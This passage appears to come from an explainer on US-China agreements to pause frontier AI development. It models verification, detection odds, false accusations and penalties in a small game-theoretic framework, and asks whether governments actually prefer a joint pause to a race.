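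Inspectors would probably need access to the computers. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. They say technologies such as chips that report how people use them might help, but these don't yet exist at scale.

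Some agreements are still possible. The largest training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide completely, and employees may talk. A treaty limited to those runs would have a higher d than one that covered all dangerous research, but it would leave more of that research uncovered.

### False alarms and pretexts

A wrong accusation does more damage between rival states than inside a company. If an American institute announced that a Chinese model was too dangerous and demanded a pause, China might reasonably suspect that the United States wanted to stay ahead. Iran made a similar complaint about the Europeans' motives, even though it had less at stake commercially.

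False alarms also weaken deterrence. Suppose that a country which really has paused still faces a probability e of a mistaken penalty. Complying is then worth 4 − eF, and cheating is worth 5 − dF, so a country will comply only if

(d − e)F > 1

It will also want the agreement to be worth more than an open race, which requires 4 − eF > 2, or eF < 2. If inspectors detect 50 percent of cheats and wrongly accuse 10 percent of honest countries, any penalty between 2.5 and 20 satisfies both conditions. If they detect 30 percent and wrongly accuse 20 percent, no penalty works, because it must be greater than 10 to deter cheating and less than 10 to make the agreement worth joining. Harsher penalties can't make up for inspections below a certain quality.

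The two countries could reduce the risk by designing the tests together and having experts from both sides run them. An alarm could also trigger only a short pause for both countries while they investigated, with heavier penalties after they had confirmed a breach. A mistaken accusation would then do less harm, though a country that had cheated would gain some time.

### Whether the race is a coordination problem

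All of this assumes that both countries would rather pause together than race together. Some of the people who take advanced AI most seriously instead think the United States should build it first, because they fear what China would do with a lead. Others think the danger is small and a pause would waste years of medical and economic progress. Karnofsky has a similar doubt about some of the companies close behind the leaders.

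If a government values a joint race at 5 and a joint pause at 4, it will turn down the treaty even if inspection is perfect and its rival is completely trustworthy. To accept, it would first have to believe that the danger is real, and a warning sign that both countries' scientists accept might do more to convince it than any penalty.
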